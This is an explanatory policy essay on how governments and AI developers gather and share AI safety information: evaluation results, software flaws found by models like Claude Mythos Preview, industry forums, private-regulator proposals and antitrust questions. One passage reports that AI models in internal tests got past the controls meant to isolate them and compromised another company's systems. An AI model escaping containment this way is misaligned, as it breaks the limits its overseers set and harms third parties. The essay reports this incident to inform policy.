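# How governments gather and share AI safety information securely

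## What AI safety information is, who holds it and who needs it

AI safety information consists of non-trivial facts about what an AI system can do, how it fails, what protects it and what harm it has caused or nearly caused. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually learn these facts first, often before they put a model on sale. Governments want the facts to prepare defences, write sensible rules and warn the people who run banks, hospitals and power grids. Some of the facts would also help attackers, and others are worth money to competitors. Governments therefore have to obtain the information and share it without losing control of it.

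A case from April 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Maintainers had fixed that flaw by the day of the announcement. However, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that they had fully patched fewer than 1% of all the vulnerabilities found. Anthropic kept the model off general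 sale and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. That left the questions of who else needed to know, how much they needed to know, and how soon.

Different groups need different information. The maintainer of a flawed program needs the exact details of the flaw immediately and can do very little with a general warning. A hospital cannot repair the program, but it can prepare to install many patches quickly if it knows that a machine now finds flaws at this rate. A government planning for attacks also wants to know how much skill the attacker must still supply, which a list of flaws would not show. Carlini and colleagues had some evidence on this. Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's next-best model did so twice in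 several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack overnight and had a complete one by morning.

Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon. Fadilpašić's *'Act now'* (2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away. On 5 November a second frontier developer, OpenAI, introduced a restricted flaw-finding model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. One company was therefore the only holder of such a tool, and could choose who prepared first, for at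 most seven months.

### Six kinds of information

AI safety information includes more than test results and software flaws. The table lists six kinds and shows who holds each first, who could act on it and what damage a leak would do.

| Kind | Who usually holds it first | Who could act on it | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results: what a model can do under test | The developer, or an outside tester with access | Testing and security agencies, regulators, operators who must prepare | Attackers learn which uses of the model work; rivals learn how far the developer has got |
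| Incidents and near misses | The developer and, where there is one, the victim | Other developers with similar systems, cyber agencies, the police | Others copy the method before anyone closes the gap; the company faces lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Software vulnerabilities | Whoever ran the model that found them | The software's maintainer, then everyone who must install the patch | Attackers can break into every unpatched system |
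| Security of model weights | The developer and its cloud provider | Security and counter-intelligence agencies | Thieves learn how to take the model itself |
| Safeguards and their known gaps | The developer and its testers | Other developers, government testers | Users learn how to get round the safeguards |
| Development plans: computing power, training schedules, expected abilities | The developer and its suppliers | Officials who plan budgets, staff and rules | Competitors gain; the direct danger to the public is small |

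Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's consent. To judge the risk of theft, a government needs to know how a company guards its weights, but that information could also help a thief. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers to report these security measures and their internal test results, but the government later abandoned it.

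Developers' plans are less dangerous to disclose but more commercially sensitive. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that developers file a "training run report" before, during and after training a large model. The report would give the amount of computing power, the number and type of chips, their location and provider, and the results of every evaluation. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that early access to the finished model could not replace the report, because the government lacked the expertise to run some of the evaluations itself, it could not learn some facts just by using the model, and a report could arrive before training ended.

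Evidence about an incident is often split between two organizations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests, run with reduced safeguards, in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had the record of what its models did, and Hugging Face had the record of what happened to its systems, so a government would have needed to hear from both to get a full account.

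Government agencies sometimes learn safety information before the developer does. The US government's testing centre needed no help from the Chinese company Z.ai to assess its model GLM-5.2, because anyone can download the model's weights. An agency that uses a model to look for software flaws is also the first to know what it finds. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, found four vulnerabilities this way in software that EU institutions use, and that Poland's CERT Polska found six in a widely used brand of router software. Both agencies then had to decide whom to tell about the vulnerabilities.

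### Four flows

AI safety information moves from companies to governments, between agencies, between governments, and from governments to outside parties such as operators, researchers and the public.

Companies mostly deal with a specialised testing body. In the United States this is a centre in the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact within the government, responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its $10 million annual allocation is about one-eighth of its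 British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", as quoted in *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that can request information from developers and punish breaches of the EU's AI Act.

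Companies also share information with foreign governments and international bodies without going through another government. For example, OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland.

The government agency that receives a warning is often not the one that can use it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend American infrastructure, from banks to power plants. Anthropic had briefed both CISA and CAISI on its Mythos Preview model, a company official said in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026). Two weeks after the model was announced, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access to it, although the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it.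 An agency that has only been briefed knows that a danger exists but can't try the model on the networks it has to defend. The head of the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. In October, a White House official gave trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department as a reason for moving three CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

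The clearest example of sharing between governments is that the UK institute gives its American counterpart the results of pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests of a model before its public release. Winter and Bullock add that the two have run some of these tests together. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, wider sharing is harder because the findings are commercially sensitive and may involve national security, the institutes have different legal powers, and some countries lack the staff to interpret what they receive.

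Governments also share AI safety information with outsiders. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, to make sure they knew of the risks and were taking precautions. The article relies on anonymous sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. The Five Eyes warning in June was public. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange threat information, shares information more widely than a private meeting but less widely than a public notice.

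Companies can share safety information with one another without any government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly for this purpose, and its members have an information-sharing agreement. How well this works affects how much governments need to do.

### What "secure" means

A secure channel has to keep information confidential and accurate, deliver it in time and hold the recipient to the agreed purpose. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted only a limited set of trusted officials to see unredacted reports, because a leak could give rival developers an advantage or show criminals a method. But information that stays secret can still fail the people who rely on it if it is wrong, if it comes too late or if the recipient uses it for another purpose.

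Making sure that safety information is accurate takes work. Anthropic hired professionals to check its model's reports of flaws by hand before sending them to maintainers. Carlini and colleagues report that these reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. This is encouraging, but the company chose the reviewers, and most of its findings had not yet been checked this way. Warnings can also become less accurate as they are passed on. Ovais Rehman Shah, writing in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, points out that the bank meeting of 7 April produced no written record, so each bank's lawyers had to work out for themselves what their chief executive had heard and what it obliged the bank to do.

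How early a government needs information depends on how it will use it. Mulani and Whittlestone asked for reports at least a month before training and a month before release. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A month may be enough to test a model, but it is unlikely to be enough to repair the software that the model can break. After Anthropic reports a flaw, it allows up to 90 days plus another 45 before it publishes the details.

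The agreed purpose matters because the same information can be used for conflicting purposes. Agencies are known to stockpile hacking exploits for future use, as Defense One notes, so a company that reports an unpatched flaw to get it fixed may wonder whether some part of the government would rather leave it open. A regulator could also use a bad test result against the company that ran the test, and Mulani and Whittlestone feared that developers would then test less. The usual remedy is a use limit, a rule that restricts what a recipient may use the information for. The June order calls for use limits, along with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and safeguards against insider threats.

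Confidentiality can prevent outsiders from checking whether a finding is accurate. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes of various unpublished findings. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the string and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published and has not changed since. This stops a company from inventing a discovery afterwards, but it does not show that the discovery was correct. Readers cannot judge that until they receive the document.

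### The legal terms

Winter and Bullock divide the relevant laws into transparency requirements, which oblige a company to publish information, and reporting requirements, which oblige it to give information to a government body, usually in confidence. Publication lets academics and civil society see the information too, but a confidential report can contain much more. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI rely mainly on publication, while the EU's code of practice for developers calls for fuller documents, some of which go to the AI Office.

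Some of what a company would put only in a confidential report is a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Classified information is material that a government has formally restricted because its release could damage national security. Reading it requires a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check. The June order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, under which agencies will share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company's engineers may not automatically learn what the government found in their own model.

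An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The term covers cases that neither trade secrecy nor classification was designed for. For example, a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards may have no commercial value and may never pass through a government office.

### Who should run the channels

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want government only to enforce existing law and help industry regulate itself, which would leave most of the exchange of information to the companies. Winter and Bullock hold that the government's role as coordinator is "difficult to entirely replace with private governance mechanisms". They are among those who support a legal duty for developers to report certain information to the government. Some officials and analysts regard the results as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, whereas critics such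 as Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the government should explain its decisions in public.

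## The case for leaving the exchange to industry

The people who understand AI models best mostly work for the companies that build them. A government that wants to know how a model fails has to ask the engineers who trained it, and it needs staff who can understand the answer. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) also expects a government regulator to adopt new technology more slowly than a private regulator doing the same job, and to have less money.

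His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Although both parties supported the controls, Ball found the office short of funds and using outdated computer systems. He infers that Congress might also underfund an AI regulator it created, while philanthropists are ready to pay for a private one. The small budget of the US government's AI testing centre fits this prediction, but the much larger budget of its British counterpart doesn't, so the problem may lie with Congress rather than with governments in general. Ball also concedes that both centres had, by most accounts, hired able staff.

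The argument about candour is harder to answer. A company that tells a regulator about a failure may be handing over evidence against itself, and Ball points out that another agency with harsher powers might also obtain it. A rival company can't impose fines, and it can use the information immediately. A developer that hears of a new jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, can try it on its own model and fix the weakness. A commenter on the web forum GreaterWrong, in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, guesses that a company's lawyers and press officers would be more willing to let sensitive safety research go to other developers than to the public.

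But competitors also have reasons to withhold information from each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists competitive disadvantage, along with regulatory penalty and legal liability, among the fears that quickly make sharing worthless. A company might well give a regulator its training schedule in confidence but refuse to give it to a competitor. The argument from candour works best for information that helps every developer defend itself and gives none a commercial lead.

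### Private regulators with public licences

Ball still wants outside oversight of companies. Under his framework, a legislature sets up a commission made up of the heads of expert agencies and appointees of Congress and the president. The commission licenses private bodies that can show technical and legal competence and independence from industry. A developer may voluntarily apply to one of these bodies for certification. The body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer against them once a year.

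Developers that join get a safe harbour from tort, the law under which injured people sue for compensation. If a user misuses a certified developer's model and harms somebody, the victim can't sue the developer. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so it probably wouldn't have applied to OpenAI when its models compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. Ball would accept weaker versions, for example one that stops applying above $500 million of property damage.

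The private body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the private body's licence. If the body loses its licence, every developer it has certified loses its protection at once. Ball intends this second sanction to stop companies from all choosing the most lenient body, since each of them would then depend on the good behaviour of the others. He calls it a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. There are so few frontier developers that revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, and a commission might hesitate for that reason alone.

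Most of the information stays with the private body. The commission learns what it can by auditing that body for a new licence or investigating a complaint. Ball lists government testing for national security risks among the practices a good system would encourage, and a private body could write such testing into its standards. But no step in his outline requires the private body to warn an agency about a dangerous result. Under this system, an auditor inside Anthropic could have learned before CISA what Claude Mythos Preview could do, and would have had no duty to tell the agency.

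Ball took much of his design from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government first sets an outcome, either as a number, such as an accident rate, or as a principle. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and licensing is supposed to keep their quality steady. With the government's authorisation, they can impose requirements on their customers and collect fines. The government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke a licence.

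Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts grants the licences. At first it applies only a general principle, roughly that the testing should give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists produce certain toxins, which it refines as it learns. The testers examine the model, and the panel reviews the testers' methods and record. But to judge whether a tester has tried the best available attacks, the panel has to know what those are. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts.

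They also admit that a market of regulators is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several customers and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI is close to that case, so the scheme looks better suited to banks or self-driving cars, two of their other examples.

Independent verification organisations, which Hadfield and Freedman describe in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, are a more recent version of the idea. The government decides which outcomes matter, such as child safety or preventing a model from copying itself without permission. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan explaining how it would verify one of these outcomes and why it should be considered independent. It then designs and runs its own tests on developers that submit to verification. The government can revoke the licence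 if the plan turns out to be misleading, if the organisation loses its independence or if changes in the technology make its methods inadequate.

A developer that forgoes verification pays no fine but gives up some advantages. A bill in Ohio would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume they had been careful unless the person suing proved otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman also expect insurers to charge verified developers less, and large customers to insist on verification. In their outline, the verifying organisation has no stated duty to report a worrying test result to the government, which learns more about the verifiers than about the models.

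Agreement between the three proposals should not be given too much weight, because they come from a small circle. Hadfield co-wrote two of them, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the third.

### What rival developers have shared

Ball points to the Frontier Model Forum as a private body that already passes information between competitors. The Forum, a non-profit supported by its industry members, started in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure channels among companies, governments and other interested parties. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it could cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

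The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

- **Flaws in models**, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats to models**, such as the identity and methods of people who try to break into or manipulate them.
- **"Capabilities of concern"**, abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyber attacks or acting autonomously.

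A member that receives such information may use it only for nine listed safety and security purposes, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. This contractual limit shows that companies can restrict the use of shared information without a statute.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, where a defined event triggers a duty to notify an authority. It prefers to keep the sharing of near misses voluntary, arguing that a broad duty would make serious reports harder to spot and discourage early warnings. It also warns against arrangements in which taking part in a sharing forum can itself create a duty to report, because companies would then say less. The Forum's published accounts name no event that obliges a member to share anything, so a member that discovers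 a dangerous ability appears to decide for itself whether and when to tell the others. Outsiders can't be sure, because the full agreement isn't public, and the GreaterWrong commenter could not establish whether or how anyone would enforce it.

The agreement doesn't include governments, academics, the maintainers of vulnerable software, or developers outside the Forum, such as Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese firms like Z.ai. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. In May 2026, almost three years after receiving its mandate, it was still exploring what it might appropriately share with governments, although many developers had their own voluntary channels to CAISI.

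The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cyber security. It later said that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member firms. The claim is plausible, but the Forum gave no figures and no example of a weakness that one company fixed because another had warned it, so outsiders cannot check it.

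*Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share methods of detecting Chinese "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is adversarial when it breaks the stronger model's terms of use. The blog is a weak source. If the report is right, it shows that fierce competitors can cooperate when all of them want to protect their products, but it doesn't show whether they would tell one another about an embarrassing failure.

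Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and its rivals should have surprised nobody (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best score on a standard programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. Yet Meserole said policymakers' awareness of the trend had been "relatively low".

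Meserole concluded that the existing channels need strengthening. A less friendly reading is that the companies best placed to see the trend had spent three years building a channel that didn't yet reach the government. Neither reading is quite fair to the other side. The Forum also publishes material about capabilities on its website, and much of the evidence he cited was public, so officials could have followed the trend without a private briefing.

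### Centres that already exist

The IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for the information technology industry, makes the narrower case that existing centres should handle AI threats. It was responding to the Trump administration's July 2025 proposal for a new centre, the AI-ISAC. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing or customised malware. An existing centre looks at all the threats to its members together and can tell them which to deal with first. A centre for a single sector also knows how an attack would play out in that sector. Trusted procedures for exchanging sensitive intelligence with the government already exist, and the IT-ISAC says nothing prevents officials from using them today.

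The IT-ISAC obviously benefits from not having a new competitor, but its argument is a good one for intelligence about attackers. A hospital that already receives ransomware warnings doesn't need a second subscription just because criminals have started using a language model. The argument is weaker when the model itself is the problem. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, there was no outside attacker to describe. Nor is there one when an evaluation finds that an unreleased model could help make a pathogen. Meserole sees the Forum's agreement as a complement to the older centres, and he too would build on trusted relationships before creating new institutions.

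The IT-ISAC isn't asking the government to withdraw, either. It wants officials to send more intelligence through channels that industry already runs.

### Antitrust law and safe harbours

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on matters they ought to decide separately, such as prices or how much to produce. Exchanges of sensitive information between rivals attract suspicion because they can lead to such an agreement without anyone writing it down. Safety information is often sensitive in this way. If one developer warns another that its next model has a dangerous ability, it also reveals roughly how good the model is and perhaps when it will appear. If both then postpone their releases, a customer could call the delay a cartel's restriction of supply, however good the motive.

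Ball concludes that developers need an intermediary, either a government or a private body, to pass the information between them. Winter and Bullock, who generally favour a strong role for government, agree that deregulation could help. They suggest a safe harbour, or official guidance, making clear that developers don't break antitrust law when they share specified kinds of safety information through the Forum or a similar body. These would naturally include jailbreaks, attack methods and dangerous test results, but not information about prices or customers. A joint decision to delay a model would need separate and more careful treatment, since it restricts what customers can buy.

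Companies cannot grant themselves this antitrust protection. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so a public enforcer or a customer who didn't sign can still bring an antitrust case. Guidance from an enforcement agency shows how that agency intends to act but, unlike a statute, doesn't bind a court hearing a private lawsuit.

The Forum says that its legal arrangements already keep the exchange within antitrust law. Even so, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. Legal uncertainty is probably one reason the Forum's agreement is so narrow, though the Forum says the narrow scope keeps the exchange useful. The members would need a government decision on these legal questions before they could widen the agreement with confidence.

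### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Some of the companies no longer argue for voluntary exchange alone. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of AI research. A government agency could block a model or withdraw it from use. Anthropic had earlier supported state laws that require companies to publish information, but Amodei now thought those laws insufficient.

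In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. The commitment needed no legislation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. These evaluators may notice things that a company would leave out of a written report. But a government agency would learn what they found only if their terms allowed them to share it or if the company chose to.

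On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures may improve what a company knows about itself, but none involves sending test results or incident reports to an agency. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the accord. That person could ask the companies for information, but the accord is voluntary and gives the overseer no legal power to demand it.

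### The public office behind the private bodies

All the developed proposals for private governance depend on a public office competent to supervise the private bodies, as their proponents acknowledge. Ball describes the commission as the source of all his private organisations' authority. Hadfield and Clark write that "regulatory markets only work if governments are willing to regulate private regulators". They warn that credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments with no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis. They also point to the American aviation regulator, which relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes and had too little money to check it. Hadfield and Freedman likewise think that private bodies can't supply the power to grant and withdraw licences themselves.

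The authors differ on how much this office must be able to do. Ball would give his commission no broad power to make rules and would have it judge mainly whether an applicant is technically capable. The commission would still need considerable expertise, because its staff would have to recognise a developer's violations to decide whether a private body had ignored them. Ball's point about money also applies to his own proposal, because a Congress that underfunds a regulator may also underfund the commission that supervises private ones.

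He could answer that a commission is smaller and cheaper. Hadfield and Clark similarly say that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Most of that saving disappears at the frontier of AI, because the Forum has only six members, and a government that can competently supervise five private regulators could probably supervise six developers.

Thierer's version avoids the difficulty because it needs no licensing office. Its drawback is that, apart from the risk to a company's reputation, the main check on the company is the enforcement of existing law, which usually comes after the harm. A hospital may win compensation for an attack, but the lawsuit comes too late to help it prepare.

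Once its proponents accept the public office, the case for industry is about who should do the testing and who should host the technical exchange between developers. It is fairly strong on both. Private testers can compete and specialise, and engineers at rival companies can fix one another's jailbreaks without an official present. Fear of punishment also remains a good reason not to send every near miss to a regulator, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a discovery that outsiders have to act on. The people who run hospitals and power grids don't belong to the Forum, and if a private auditor has no duty to warn them, they are as unprepared as if nobody had tested the model.

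## The case for government as coordinator

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case for industry. They think private bodies are more flexible than government agencies and can draw on the developers' own staff and money. For now, they would limit public institutions mostly to coordinating private parties and helping them talk to one another. But they want governments to learn how to do this before an emergency. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", a government avoids heavy rules in the short term and spends freely on being able to act later. The strategy includes secure channels for safety information, along with hiring, testing and whistleblower protection.

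### The argument in steps

The argument is spread across their essay. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody can yet say reliably what such systems will do or which rules would suit them.
3. A technology that important, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments take years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and information-sharing, and draft lawful powers.
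5. In an emergency, a better-informed government can respond less heavily.
6. Private governance can't easily take over the whole of the government's role as coordinator.
7. Therefore governments should build secure channels now, before they know whether they will need them.

Winter and Bullock call the government's role "difficult to entirely replace" rather than impossible to replace, so a private forum that did most of the work well would not refute them. They use stronger language about government regulation, calling some of its advantages "difficult, if not impossible, to replace".

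The case for information-sharing channels depends less on the forecast about the next ten years than the forecast's place in the list suggests. A reader who expects nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution can still accept the case, because Claude Mythos Preview alone made it necessary to warn banks and hospitals. The forecast mainly affects how much to spend. Winter and Bullock would pay for a measure even if there were a 95% chance of the money achieving nothing. That reasoning works for money, but a leak of stored dangerous test results could do harm even if the emergency never came.

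The American testing centre's history supports the claim that channels take years to build. The centre dates from 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It did not have agreements with five companies until May 2026. The voluntary testing framework was faster. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, two months after the executive order of 2 June that led to it. But the government already had a testing centre and an intelligence agency to run it. Hiring staff, building secure facilities and earning the companies' trust probably take longer than writing documents.

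So far, one hard case has tested the claim that knowledge leads to a lighter response. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic cut off every customer because complying selectively would have been difficult. The government and the company disagreed about a perceived jailbreak. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order and already had a testing agreement with Lutnick's department.

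So a government with privileged access to a company's models still responded heavy-handedly. RUSI adds that the White House and Anthropic were later working on a framework for assessing how severe a flaw is, which suggests that they had lacked a shared way to rate severity, not a way to communicate. Winter and Bullock claim only that a better-informed government's response "will have to be" less heavy-handed, meaning that the government can show restraint but may choose not to.

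### Which jobs need a government

Winter and Bullock state the coordination claim in one sentence and give little argument specifically for it. Looking at the jobs a coordinator does would test the claim.

**Comparing a finding with classified intelligence.** Suppose a test shows that a model can break into a particular make of industrial controller. The urgency depends partly on whether a hostile state is already looking for a way into those controllers, and perhaps only an intelligence agency knows that. A private tester can make the comparison only if the government lets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money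 from the developers they would assess. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a model's cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Outsiders could therefore do much of the technical work, while the government decided who saw the intelligence. Winter and Bullock add that no AI company has the government's decades of experience with classification and security clearances.

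The AI industry already convenes rival companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but a government can bring in companies outside it. xAI, which is not a member, signed a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, it also signed the White House Accord, which President Trump published on the day he hosted the companies.

Governments have a clearer advantage with companies they already supervise. In April, City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported plans for British financial authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre to discuss Mythos at a standing group on the financial sector's resilience, chaired by the Bank of England's risk chief. A bank is more likely to attend a meeting run by its regulator than one proposed by a software company.

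Governments and private bodies can both warn people who have no commercial tie to the developer. Anthropic, for example, reports flaws to the maintainers of free software, who are not its customers, and any company can publish a general warning. But a developer may not know which small hospitals run an affected program and may have little reason to find out, while a health regulator usually has a list of the hospitals it oversees.

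**Compelling action.** A private association can expel a member, and a private auditor can withdraw a certificate, but neither can stop a company that is willing to accept the penalty. Winter and Bullock imagine a consortium of developers whose safety standards are better than anything the government could write, and point out that it still couldn't bind a company that refused to follow them. The directive of 12 June did bind Anthropic. A member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to act, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

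**Speaking to other states.** Companies brief foreign agencies and give them models, but they can't promise a foreign government that their own government will let the next model leave the country or keep a shared secret. According to NIST, the American centre's mandate includes representing US interests abroad, which covers opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome. Other governments may therefore not always see the centre as a neutral source of safety information.

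The description of government as "difficult to entirely replace" is therefore about right. A private body cannot compel anyone or make promises on behalf of a state, and it needs the government's permission to access intelligence. It could convene people and issue warnings, but it would reach some people and miss others.

### Illustration (a): the unsent warning

Some invented numbers show why a company might keep quiet. A developer finds a weakness that affects other organisations as well. Warning them would cost it 3, in legal fees, lawsuits and bad publicity. The warning would bring the developer 1, perhaps in goodwill, and would bring everyone else 20. The developer counts only its own gains and losses:

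1 − 3 = −2

It stays silent, although a warning would have left everybody together better off by 1 + 20 − 3 = 18.

Now suppose a safe harbour protects the sender from lawsuits and cuts the cost by 2.2, to 0.8. The developer gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 by sending the warning, so it does so without being compelled. But if the next warning brought the developer only 0.7, it would lose 0.1 by sending it and would stay silent again. The protection also may not eliminate the full 2.2. Some of it may be compensation that injured people would otherwise have received, in which case they now bear that part of the cost.

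A duty to report leaves the cost of sending a warning at 3 but adds a fine for concealment. Since the developer loses 2 by sending the warning, the average fine for staying silent must exceed 2. If the regulator discovers one concealed weakness in four, each fine must exceed 8. The duty works better when combined with protection, because the fine can be smaller. In the case where a protected warning falls short by 0.1, a fine just above 0.4 would be enough at the same rate of discovery.

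Companies can solve part of the problem themselves. Suppose each of the Forum's six members finds one weakness a year and warns the other five. If a member loses 2 by sending its warning and gains 1 from each of the five it receives, it ends the year 3 ahead. Such an agreement could last without any law, provided members could catch anyone who took warnings and sent none.

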